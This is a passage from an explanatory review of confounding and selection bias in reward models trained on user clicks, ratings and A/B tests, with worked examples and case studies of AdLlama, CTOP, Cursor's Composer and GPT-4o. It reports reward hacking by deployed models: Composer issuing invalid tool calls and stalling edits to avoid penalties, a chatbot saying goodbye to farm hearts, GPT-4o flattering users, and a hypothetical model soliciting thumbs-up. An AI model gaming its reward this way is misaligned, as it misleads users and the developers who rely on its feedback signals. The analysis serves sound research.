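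They also tested what happens when both parts are wrong, using film reviews with an artificial preference rule. Over 500 simulations, the estimate with two wrong parts had a much larger error than the others and hardly improved beyond 800 samples, while one correct part was enough to bring the error down. In training, their method beat PPO and DPO at summarising Reddit posts, according to a GPT-4o-based judge. They clipped the largest weights to keep training stable, which gives up some of the theoretical guarantee. The results support double robustness as a way to handle modelling errors, but they provide little evidence about hidden confounders, because a language model writes both responses and a person compares them, so there is no confounded log.

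*Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the abbreviation CPO for a different method, which estimates the causal effect of changing a prompt and then picks the best candidate. Replacing its causal reward model with an ordinary predictive one lowered accuracy at every level of difficulty.

### Logs in which users chose the model

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, May 2026) addresses the related problem of comparing language models from usage logs when users picked the model. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and also rate its summaries more generously. The model's average rating then partly reflects who uses it.

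They combine the log with a small experiment that assigns models at random, and with a simulator that reruns every model on stored inputs. Let $r^*(x,m)$ be the average rating in the experiment for output $m$ on input $x$. The value of model $a$ on that input is

$$q(x,a) = E_{M\sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid x,a)}\big[r^*(x,M)\big].$$

If readers in the experiment rate concise summaries of an article 0.6 and long ones 0.5, and reruns show that model A is concise 80% of the time and model B 30%, the models' values are 0.58 and 0.53. This calculation does not use the log. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the simulator are enough to identify the values, while the log can only make the estimates more precise.

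The proof assumes that the user's hidden traits affect the output only through the recorded input, which rules out multi-turn conversations. It also assumes that the choice of model affects ratings only through the output, so it would fail if readers could see a model's name and favoured a brand. The experiment must also have covered the kinds of output that the simulator produces.

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using the log, and none was always best. One benchmark used summaries of 48 news articles by 20 systems. The summaries were real, but an artificial rule decided which model each user chose. They measured regret, the average reward lost by recommending the model that looked best for an article instead of the one that was best. With 2,000 log entries and 20 randomised ratings, a method that used only the experiment had a regret of 0.0170, against 0.0128 for the best method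 that used the log. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128. But using only the log ranked second overall, so the artificial confounding did little harm to these recommendations.

They also tried a doubly robust correction when estimating each model's average value. With 20,000 log entries and 100 to 800 randomised ratings, it reduced the average error of the log-only method from 0.048 to 0.039, but nearly doubled that of the experiment-only method, from 0.084 to 0.161. With 20 models, 200 randomised ratings leave about ten for each, and a correction based on ten ratings is very noisy. For the method that pooled the log with the experiment, the correction increased the error at 100 and 200 randomised ratings and reduced it at 800. In a simulation with strong self-selection and a deliberately crude reward model, the correction cut the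 error from 0.066 to 0.015 with 3,200 randomised ratings. A small experiment can therefore remove the bias of a confounded reward model and still make the estimate worse, if the noise it adds is larger than the bias it removes.

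## When users choose what to ask and whether to respond

Chatbot users write the questions and may rate the answers, so the same trait can affect both what someone asks and which answers they like. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask technical questions and also like technical answers. A reward model trained on their preferences may learn that everyone likes technical answers.

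Suppose a medical chatbot has 500 clinicians and 500 patients as users. Each user asks one question and chooses between a technical answer and a plain one. 80% of clinicians and 30% of patients prefer the technical answer, however they word the question.

| Wording of the question | Clinicians | Patients | Share preferring the technical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 450 | 50 | 75% |
| Plain | 50 | 450 | 35% |

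Technical wording in a question seems to make users 40 percentage points more likely to prefer jargon, although it doesn't change anyone's preferences. A patient who copies a phrase from a lab report into a question will get a technical answer. The reward model predicts that patients will prefer that answer 75% of the time, but only 30% do.

An experiment on the current users would not reveal the problem, because they all see both answers and 75% is the correct figure for the people who now ask technical questions. That figure becomes wrong when different people start asking such questions. If the chatbot opened to the public and patients asked 400 of every 500 technical questions, only 40% of the people asking them would prefer the technical answer.

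### The helpful and harmless dialogues

A developer who knows who is asking can give the reward model that information. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how well this works, using a public set of dialogues from Anthropic. In one part of the data, people make ordinary requests and choose the more helpful answer. In the other, they try to get the chatbot to say something harmful, and the label marks the less harmful answer.

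Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treated helpfulness and harmlessness as two aims a user might have, and varied how often the aim matched the type of prompt. At a match rate of 0.5, the type of prompt was unrelated to the aim. At 1.0, everyone who made an ordinary request wanted helpfulness, and everyone who wrote a provocative prompt wanted harmlessness. Each pair in the original data is labeled for only one aim, so the mismatched cases needed synthetic labels. For comparison, the match rate between profession and wording in the medical example is 0.9.

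They compared three reward models, all of which knew the user's aim:

- *Base*: one network takes the aim as an input along with the text.
- *Two-headed*: a shared network turns the text into an internal representation, and each aim has its own output head, which computes the score from it.
- *Adversarial*: the two-headed model gains an opponent that tries to guess the aim from the shared representation. Training pushes the representation to make the guess fail, in the hope that the heads will rely on features that matter for both types of prompt.

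All three learn from pairs of answers with the standard reward-model loss, $L_{\text{pref}}$, and give a separate reward $r_c$ for each aim $c$. In the usual form of adversarial training, the opponent minimises its prediction error, $L_{\text{adv}}$, while the rest of the model minimises $L_{\text{pref}} - \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to hiding the aim.

The important test used mismatched cases, such as a provocative prompt from a user who wants the most helpful answer. When prompt type and user aim always matched in training, all three models got between 53.5% and 54.9% of these cases right, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving a model the user's aim or a more elaborate design barely helped.

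### Why no architecture can repair missing overlap

With a complete match, the training data contain no mismatched cases, so they cannot favour one treatment of those cases over another. Let $t(x)$ be the aim that goes with the type of prompt $x$, and take any reward $r_c(x,y)$ that fits the training data. Now define a second reward,

$$r'_c(x,y) = r_c(x,y) + \mathbf{1}[c \neq t(x)]\,d(x,y),$$

where the indicator is 1 for a mismatched case and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is any function at all. The two rewards have exactly the same training loss, because the added term is zero in every training example. But a suitable $d$ can reverse every preference in the mismatched cases. One reward could be right about all of them and the other wrong about all of them, and no amount of data of the same kind would tell them apart.

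An architecture can only make one of these rewards more likely than another. The head for helpfulness was never trained on provocative prompts, so its scores for them depend on how it happens to extrapolate. When aim and prompt type always go together, the adversarial model also can't hide the aim without hiding whether the prompt is an ordinary request or a provocation, which is information a head may need to score the answer. The few points above 50% presumably come from qualities that serve both aims, such as coherence.

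At a match of 0.9, one case in ten is mismatched, and a design that uses those cases well can help. The developer could also collect more of them, for example by asking clinicians to judge answers to patients' questions and patients to judge answers to clinicians' questions. Even 100 such judgements would be more informative about the mismatched cases than another million matched judgements.

The experiment gave the models an advantage by supplying the correct aim. Most chatbots don't ask users about their aims. Without that information, a reward model can only learn the average taste of the people who send each kind of prompt, as in the medical example.

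### Weighting the people who respond

Users also choose whether to give feedback. If clinicians rate answers more often than patients do, the ratings will overstate the appeal of jargon even when both groups ask the same question. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRM*, address this kind of selective feedback in logs of clicks, copies and upvotes. (It is a different method from the CausalRM of Yang and colleagues.)

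CausalRM estimates the probability that a user will give feedback on a response, known as the propensity, and weights each piece of feedback by the inverse of that probability, as in importance weighting. A response with a 10% chance of getting a rating receives a weight of 10, so its rating also represents nine similar responses that got no rating. The method also changes the loss to allow for wrong labels, such as a thumbs-down that a satisfied user pressed by accident.

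Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, write out a correction for wrong labels. Let μ be the share of satisfied users whose recorded verdict is negative, and ν the share of dissatisfied users whose recorded verdict is positive. A recorded verdict $y$, which is 1 or 0, then counts as

$$\frac{y-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

When both error rates are 10%, a thumbs-up counts as 1.125 and a thumbs-down as −0.125. These values cancel the errors on average, though not for any single rating. The formula works only if μ + ν is less than one, because otherwise a thumbs-up would not indicate that the user was satisfied.

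Suppose the medical chatbot shows the same technical answer to all 1,000 users, and 80% of clinicians and 30% of patients like it. Then 550 users, or 55%, like the answer. Forty percent of clinicians and 10% of patients rate it, whether or not they like it, and one rating in ten is wrong.

| | Clinicians | Patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who see the answer | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Thumbs up / thumbs down | 148 / 52 | 17 / 33 | 165 / 85 |
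| Satisfied raters, after correcting labels | 160 | 15 | 175 |
| Weight | 2.5 | 10 | – |
| Estimated satisfied users | 400 | 150 | 550 |

The raw ratings are 66% positive, while the two corrections together recover the true 55%. Correcting only the labels would give 175 out of 250, or 70%, which is further from the truth than the raw figure because the wrong labels in this example happened to offset part of the bias from selective feedback.

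### What the weights can and cannot correct

The developer can assign the weights of 2.5 and 10 only by knowing which users are clinicians. Without that information, the developer sees only that 250 of 1,000 users rated the answer, so every rating gets a weight of 4 and the estimate stays at 70%. The developer also needs a record of the answers that nobody rated, because a list of ratings alone doesn't show how many people stayed silent. If patients never rated anything, no weighting of the ratings could represent them.

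The CausalRM abstract defines the propensity as the chance of feedback "for a given response". If it depends only on the prompt and the response, every rating of the same response to the same prompt has the same weight, and the weights cancel out of that response's average. A reward model flexible enough to fit every text would therefore learn the same scores with or without the weights. The weights do affect a less flexible model, which can reduce its errors on some texts only by making larger errors on others. They make errors on the kinds of text that users rarely rate count for more in training.

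A harder problem arises when the decision to respond depends on what the user thought. Wang and colleagues motivate their weights with users who mostly respond to answers they feel strongly about. If everyone feels the same way about an answer, its text may be enough to predict how many will respond. If opinions differ, the satisfied and dissatisfied readers of one answer can respond at different rates, $s_1$ and $s_0$, and then

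$$\text{odds of a positive rating} = \text{true odds of satisfaction}\times\frac{s_1}{s_0}.$$

Strong feelings don't bias the ratings here as long as satisfied and dissatisfied patients are equally likely to respond. Suppose instead that 4% of the satisfied patients and 12% of the dissatisfied ones respond. The 150 satisfied patients then leave 6 positive ratings and the 350 dissatisfied patients leave 42 negative ones, so the positive share is 12.5% instead of 30%. Weighting doesn't change this share, because all 48 ratings come from patients who saw the same answer and therefore receive the same weight.

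A developer cannot determine the ratio $s_1/s_0$ from the log, because the log contains no opinions from users who did not respond. If the developer believes that dissatisfied patients are between one and three times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, they can only conclude that the satisfaction rate is between 12.5% and 30%.

A language model can exploit this gap by changing who responds. Suppose half of all users are satisfied, and 5% of satisfied and dissatisfied users alike leave a rating, so half of the ratings are positive. The model then adds "If this helped, please give it a thumbs-up" to its answers, and the response rate rises to 10% among satisfied users but stays at 5% among dissatisfied users. Two thirds of the ratings are now positive, a gain of 17 points, although users are no more satisfied than before. A randomised experiment would show the same gain, because it randomises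 which answer a user sees but not whether the user rates it.

### Estimating the wrong labels

Correcting for wrong labels requires knowing the error rates, and Pan and colleagues point out that we generally cannot identify them from noisy feedback alone. If 34% of ratings are positive, the true satisfaction rate could be 34% with no errors, or 30% if 10% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users give the wrong rating.

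Error rates are also likely to differ between texts. Suppose a warm answer and a curt one each satisfy half of their readers, but 40% of the warm answer's dissatisfied readers press thumbs-up out of politeness, compared with 10% for the curt answer. If there are no other errors, the warm answer gets 70% positive ratings and the curt one 55%. Correcting both with the average rate of 25% gives 60% and 40%, which widens the false gap from 15 points to 20. Correcting with a single error rate never changes which text scores higher, because it subtracts the same number from every average and divides by the same number.

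CleanRM therefore estimates separate error rates for each prompt and response, using a small set of trusted labels. It adjusts the rates until the corrected labels resemble the trusted ones on similar texts. Pan and colleagues tested it on three datasets, reserving 5% of the training data as trusted labels and flipping some of the others at rates that varied between examples. On HelpSteer, a set of about 37,000 rated answers, ordinary training gave an R² of −0.187, which is worse than always predicting the average. A version of CleanRM with a single error rate reached 0.100, and the full method reached 0.343. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions. It depends on the level of the predictions as well as their order, so a single rate can improve it without improving the ranking.)

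According to Pan and colleagues, developers can get trusted labels from expert audits or repeated annotation. These labels can correct for accidental clicks, but they may not reveal what the original user thought. For example, a panel of clinicians could agree that a technical answer is excellent even though the patient who asked didn't understand it.

### When a missing click could mean anything

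Clicks, copies and shares raise another problem, because users have no corresponding button to show that they dislike an answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for such data. In their example, a copy is recorded only if the user likes the answer and is "active", meaning ready to copy an answer they like.

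| User | Likes the answer | Active | Copy recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

People often copy a useful factual answer but seldom copy a reply in casual conversation. Suppose 60% of users like each kind of answer, and 80% of those who like a factual answer copy it, but only 10% of those who like a conversational reply do. The copy rates are then 48% and 6%. A reward model that treats a failure to copy as dislike will strongly favour factual answers.

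ImplicitRM instead divides the uncopied cases among the last three groups in the table. If $p$ is the probability that a user likes the answer and $t$ the probability that the user is active, then

$$\Pr(\text{likes the answer}\mid\text{no copy}) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}.$$

This is 23% for the factual answer and 57% for the conversational one. One network estimates $p$ and another estimates $t$. Training alternates between assigning uncopied cases to the groups based on these estimates and improving the estimates based on those assignments.

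Wang and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased training loss if the group probabilities are correct. But the log gives only the copy rate, $pt$. A rate of 6% could come from $p = 0.6$ and $t = 0.1$ or from $p = 0.1$ and $t = 0.6$. The training equations also stay the same if $p$ and $t$ swap places, so we cannot tell from the copies alone which network has learned satisfaction and which has learned activity. Telling them apart requires something more, such as further assumptions about the two networks or direct evidence of what users thought.

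The derivation also assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, whether a user is active is independent of whether they like the answer. This assumption fails if, for example, clinicians both like technical answers more than patients do and copy more of what they like. The copies would then overrepresent the clinicians' taste, just as the ratings did.

### Tests on simulated feedback

CausalRM and ImplicitRM both use HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful content. The scores in these datasets come from annotators or, in UltraFeedback, from GPT-4, and none of the datasets include clicks or copies from ordinary use. The experiments therefore measure how well a method recovers known scores from simulated feedback. The abstract of *CausalRM* reports improvements of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of whether a chatbot handles harmful requests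 safely. These are probably relative gains over a model trained on uncorrected feedback, since the same group reports its ImplicitRM results that way.

For ImplicitRM, Wang and colleagues report these R² values on the original labels, which they had left unchanged in the test data:

| Dataset | Missing click treated as dislike | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
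| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

Most of the gain comes from not treating silence as dislike, a mistake the rival methods in the third column also avoid. Reinforcement learning with the ImplicitRM reward raised the WildGuardMix safety score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the reward that treated silence as dislike. Another language model judged the answers.

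ImplicitRM is motivated by the fact that factual answers get more clicks than conversation. This problem sets it apart from its rivals, but the simulation may not have included it. Wang and colleagues set the probability of being active at $0.5^{1-Y^*}$, where $Y^*$ is 1 for a liked answer and 0 for a disliked one. The probability is therefore 1 for every liked answer and 0.5 for every disliked one, and the 0.5 has no effect on the clicks because disliked answers never get any. Random masking then brought the share of liked answers with a click to a chosen level. On this description, every liked answer had the same chance of a click.

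Wang and colleagues also froze the network that estimates activity, and R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.787 to 0.646. They take this as evidence that the probability of being active varied between answers. But R² could fall just as far if the correct probability were the same for every answer and the network were frozen at the wrong value.

A test on real users would need the opinions of people who didn't click. A company could pick a random sample of conversations, ask those users whether the answer had helped, and follow up until nearly all of them replied. It could then train one reward model on the raw clicks and another with each correction, and compare their predictions with the survey answers. The sample should include users who rarely ask a given kind of question, because otherwise the test would not detect the confounding by users' own aims.

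## Deployed systems trained on clicks and ratings

Meta trained its model AdLlama to rewrite Facebook advertisements, using the click-through rates of past ones. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the training and a randomised experiment that compared AdLlama with an older model.

When an advertiser enters ad text in Meta's Ads Manager, a language model suggests variations, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. Up to five versions can run at once. The first model behind this feature, released in November 2023, was a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to imitate a curated set of rewritten ads. Meta created AdLlama by training an improved version of that model further with reinforcement learning.

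### Pairs of texts from the same ad

Meta's Multiple Text Options feature already let advertisers enter several texts of their own for one ad, so Meta had records of many ads with the same image, title and target audience but different body texts. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts with at least 2,000 views and paired texts from the same ad, treating the one with the higher click-through rate as better. This gave about 7 million pairs.

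To see what the pairing removes, write the click-through rate of text $y$ in ad $x$ as

$$c(x,y) = a(x) + t(x,y) + d(x,y) + e,$$

where $a$ is the appeal of everything except the text, $t$ is the effect of the wording, $d$ is the effect of which people saw that text, and $e$ is noise. Subtracting one text's rate from the other's gives

$$c(x,y_1) - c(x,y_2) = \big[t(x,y_1)-t(x,y_2)\big] + \big[d(x,y_1)-d(x,y_2)\big] + \big[e_1-e_2\big].$$

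The appeal $a$ cancels, as the article's appeal did in the Upworthy pairs, and so do the effects of the product, price, image and brand.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a reward model on single texts and their click-through rates. They report that it was worse at ranking similar texts, but give no figures. They explain this by saying that ranking matters more than predicting the exact rate. Confounding by $a$ could also have contributed, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

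The paired reward model picked the winner in only about 57% of held-out pairs, but the labels are noisy. If two texts get 2,000 views each and their true click-through rates are near 3% and differ by 0.2 percentage points, the better text will get more clicks only about 64% of the time, so even a model that always picked the better text would often miss the recorded winner.

During reinforcement learning the model's texts grew longer, so Jiang and colleagues added a penalty for length. After enough steps, the reward kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. They therefore used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human judgements to choose an earlier version of the model.

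### Did the ad system choose the readers?

Jiang and colleagues say that their pairs let them attribute a difference in clicks directly to the body text. That is right only if $d$ is the same for both texts, which their appendix gives a reason to doubt. They write there that Multiple Text Options "automatically tests and optimizes" to find the variation that engages audiences best. MarTech's *Responsive ads come to Facebook with Multiple Text Optimization* notes that the feature differs from Facebook's A/B testing. Jon Loomer Digital's *How Many Primary Text Variations Should You Provide?* quotes an Ads Manager message telling advertisers that more texts help to "personalize your ad for each person who sees it".

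Suppose that keen shoppers click on 5% of ads and other people on 1%, whatever the text. If keen shoppers are 60% of the people who see a text about a discount and 40% of those who see a plain one, the click-through rates are 3.4% and 2.6%. The discount text has a higher rate only because more of the people who saw it were keen shoppers. If the ad system shows discount texts disproportionately to keen shoppers across thousands of ads, the reward model will learn to favour discounts.

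*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) measures how often Facebook audiences diverge in this way. The researchers, most of whom work for Meta, studied 181,890 A/B tests. In each test, Meta randomly assigned users to one version of a campaign, but its delivery system then chose which of those users would see an ad. In 22% of comparisons, the audiences' averages differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In 3,204 tests of an ad against no ad, where the same delivery process selects both groups, the share was 0.16%. The researchers stress that Meta intends the divergence, because advertisers want to know how each version will perform with the delivery system at work.

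The 22% may be too high for AdLlama's pairs. Many of those A/B tests compared campaigns with different budgets or targeting, and when Burtch and colleagues looked only at tests with identical, tightly controlled settings, they found no imbalance. Only 20 tests qualified, however, and 17 of them came from a separate search. On the other hand, all the A/B tests began by dividing users at random, a step Jiang and colleagues do not describe in Multiple Text Options. Ordinary advertisers also have no reason to take the steps researchers take to get a clean comparison. For the experiment in *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), the researchers split the budget evenly, launched all versions together and ran them until nearly everyone in the target area had seen one.

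The threshold of 2,000 views could also bias the data. If the system stops showing a text that performs poorly at first, that text may never reach the threshold, and its pair will be missing from the data.

### The ten-week test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to AdLlama or the improved imitation model. They created about 640,000 ad variations. After adjustment for the advertisers' earlier click-through rates and other characteristics, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. Without adjustment, the rates were 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% with the imitation model.

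Access to AdLlama was assigned at random, so the gain in clicks is causal. Training on carefully paired past records produced a model that raised clicks despite any bias the delivery system left in the pairs.

Better wording may not explain all of the increase in click-through rate. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, for the same number of ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But the delivery system shows the best-performing variation more often, so more variations could raise the click-through rate even if the average text were no better.

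The test also doesn't show that anyone bought more. Jiang and colleagues use the click-through rate as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a usable signal, and they did not measure whether the people who clicked were glad they had. They never deployed a model trained on the unpaired reward, so nobody knows how much of the 6.7% gain such a model would have lost. Advertisers compete for the same readers, so a gain for half of them might shrink if all of them had AdLlama.

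### Fresh tests of product titles

Alibaba collected new data, rather than relying on old records, to train CTOP, which writes product titles for ads on one of its shopping platforms. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company wrote five new titles for each of 200,000 products and ran them for two weeks beside the human-written title. In tests of this kind, users see each of a product's titles with equal probability, which removes most confounding before training starts.

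Every new title that beat the human-written one became the preferred title in a training pair, which produced 500,000 pairs. Chen and colleagues then used a weighted form of DPO, in which a pair counted for more if the gap in clicks was large, and for half as much if the two titles did not finish in the same order in an identical parallel test.

That second weight filters out little noise. When two titles are equally good, a lucky win will repeat about half the time, so pairs that contain only noise still keep 75% of their weight on average. The choice of pairs also has a flaw similar to one in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, where the later comment always wins. Here the machine-written title always wins, so the model can lower its loss by moving away from the style of human titles, whether or not that style reduces clicks.

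On a million products outside the training data, CTOP's titles still had a click-through rate 4.76% higher than human-written ones, compared with 3.48% for ordinary DPO and 0.92% for imitating the winners. Titles from a model without any such training did 9.83% worse than the human ones. In full deployment since late 2024, CTOP's gain over human titles has been 1.11% in clicks and 1.02% in revenue per thousand views. Where advertisers pay by the click, revenue can rise with clicks even if shoppers don't buy more. These gains aren't comparable with AdLlama's 6.7%, which was measured against another model rather than human writers.

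An earlier attempt by Chen and colleagues shows that equal exposure is not enough by itself. They trained a model with DPO on 50,000 pairs from a similar test, and it beat the human title for only 42.1% of products. They attribute this result to products with few views. A model trained on pairs from products with at most 100 views ranked test pairs with 52.3% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for a model trained on pairs from products with more than 500 views.

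### Hearts and goodbyes

Unlike the two ad systems, Meta's chatbot had to deal with conversation, where the outcome may depend on everything that came before. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it on the heart emoji, which users attach to about 0.1% of its messages. Their reward model reads up to ten turns of conversation and estimates the chance that the next message will get a heart. They combined this score with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions, each on randomly chosen users.

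| Weight on hearts | Hearts, compared with no weight | Messages containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

The goodbyes are the closest thing to causal Goodhart in any published deployment. Users often give a heart as they close a chat, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. If the end of the chat causes both the goodbye and the heart, saying goodbye earlier won't earn more hearts. In one sample, the version with a weight of 0.1 answered a greeting with a farewell. The version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who typed gibberish.

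But a warm farewell may also cause some hearts, and the A/B test can't show whether it does. Even if the word caused the whole doubling, the extra goodbyes would have raised hearts by only about 2%, out of a total gain of 28%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed. To isolate the goodbye's effect, Meta would have to add or remove it at random in otherwise identical messages.

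The confounder was partly observed, since the reward model's input included the conversation. The model would have needed to learn that "bye" predicts a heart only when the user is leaving, but overlap was poor because the original chatbot seldom said "bye" at other times.

Han and colleagues worried about learning from single messages instead of pairs. In a side experiment, they took a public set of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair at random, and trained a reward model on what was left. It ranked new pairs only about 3% less accurately than one trained on full pairs. This suggests that losing the pairing does little harm, but it is little evidence about confounding. The random choice made good and bad answers equally common for every kind of prompt, so the data contained no link between prompt and outcome that the model could wrongly attribute to the answer.

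### Models that learn from their own users

Some newer systems retrain continually on how people respond to their latest output. In principle this removes a major source of confounding. The owner of a rental knows its price and chooses a title to suit. A language model knows only its prompt $x$, and given that prompt it picks its text $y$ by chance, so for any hidden circumstance $u$,

$$p(u \mid x, y) = p(u \mid x).$$

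Users who get one answer to a prompt are then no different, on average, from users who get another answer to the same prompt, so every live answer is a small randomised experiment. This holds as long as the developer compares answers that the same version of the model gave to similar prompts, and keeps all the results.

The last condition failed at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (dated March 2026 by Daily Dose of Data Science), describes a coding agent called Composer that Cursor can retrain on user responses as often as every five hours. At first, Cursor discarded cases in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer was therefore never penalized for invalid commands, and it began to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by counting these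 cases as failures.

The reward itself was also flawed. Composer lost points for bad edits but not for code it hadn't written, so it put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Its editing rate fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. In A/B tests, a retrained version made edits that stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and received 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. It also responded 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users too.

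Cursor had earlier used live data to train Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers saw fewer useless suggestions, which is an improvement, but the acceptance rate alone would make it look as if Tab had become much better at writing code.

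*AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that proposes searches on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, before the user has typed anything. Its reward is based partly on the click probability that the site's ranking system predicts, and both the model and the ranking system are updated every day. The ranking system learns from live logs, but it decided who saw what in those logs rather than choosing at random, so the reward is still observational. In a 30-day A/B test, the model nevertheless increased clicks per user by 7.42% and orders attributed to the suggestions by 10.31%. Some of those orders may not be extra sales, because the shopper might have typed the same search anyway.

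Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), another Alibaba team, argue in *Quality Over Clicks* that a suggested question can attract clicks even when the shopping assistant cannot answer it or its premise is false. They use clicked suggestions only for initial fine-tuning. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a language model scores each suggestion on whether the assistant can answer it, whether it is factual and whether it adds information, and the reward is the product of the three scores. Orders rose by 8.47% compared with a baseline that also used reinforcement learning. That baseline seems to have been an earlier version with the same kind of quality reward, so the result does not show that quality scores work better than clicks.

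### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

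OpenAI had run an A/B test before the launch, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Because users in such a test are assigned at random, flattery probably does cause approval, which makes this failure mainly a case of training on the wrong target rather than of confounding. The evidence is incomplete because the test compared whole models, not the same answer with and without praise. Selective feedback may have added to the problem if pleased users became more likely to press a feedback button.

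More randomisation would therefore not have caught the fault. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and launched because users had responded well. The remedies it later announced change the target. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later promised to test for flattery before each launch, and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

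### Failures that nobody publishes

Employees of the companies involved wrote nearly all of these accounts, and companies seldom have a reason to publish a model that didn't work. If companies tested 40 useless models at the usual 5% level, on average one would show a significant gain by luck, and that model would be the most likely to be published. Chen and colleagues do report a failed attempt, but as a step towards a system that succeeded. OpenAI explained its update only after it had released the flattering model to the public.

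Published cases of confounded rewards may be especially rare because the problem is harder to notice than a chatbot's flattery. When a model has learned a spurious cue like "affordable", the main sign is that a predicted gain fails to appear. A company that sees no improvement in an A/B test can keep its old model, and outsiders will never hear of it.

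## Whether more capable models avoid the error

Many of the models in these experiments were small or old, and a stronger one might correctly attribute a cheap house's bookings to its price rather than its title. But in the Upworthy experiments, increasing model size alone made little difference to the gap between training on paired and single headlines.

### The case against relying on scale

Some researchers in AI alignment argue that more data and larger networks cannot by themselves fix causal confusion (a model's mistakes about what causes what). Their example is someone who wears shorts and buys ice cream on sunny days. A model trained on data about clothes and purchases but not weather will learn to predict ice cream from shorts. Suppose people in shorts buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of dull ones. In a place where 80% of the days on which they wear shorts are sunny, the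 best estimate of the chance that someone in shorts buys ice cream is 77%. In a place where only 30% of those days are sunny, it is 44.5%. Pooling records from many places gives an average that may be wrong in each of them, and a larger model only fits that average more closely.

Predicting ice cream sales from the number of people wearing shorts is good enough for a seller who watches the street, but not for one who hands out shorts to increase sales. Developers make a similar switch when they train a model to predict a fixed body of data and then let it act. Its actions create situations in which the old correlations no longer hold.

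Experiments on imitation support the warning. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) found that giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), the success rate of every method without a causal adjustment fell to nearly 0% when the distribution of a hidden confounder changed, while the adjusted versions kept much more of their performance.

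Other researchers object that a deep network can infer a hidden variable from other clues, as it might infer a low price from "no frills". The sceptics reply that it can guess at such a variable but can't check the guess without labels or interventions. Another objection is that false patterns are shallow, so a model that compresses its data better should discard them. That is plausible if the price appears somewhere in the data. Otherwise, the word "affordable" improves the prediction of bookings, so a better model should keep using it.

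The best-supported objection is that language models are trained on text that describes causes. That text includes statements that correlation is not causation and that the moon causes the tides, and most people also learned their science from books. Sceptics reply that people first learn about cause and effect as babies, by dropping things and testing how their parents react, and they doubt that models will reliably apply what they learn from text.

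### What passive training can teach

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested how much a model can learn about causes by imitation alone. They trained a network on records of an expert program working on systems of five variables, whose causal links changed between episodes. The expert set each variable in turn and observed the others, then used the results to maximize a chosen variable.

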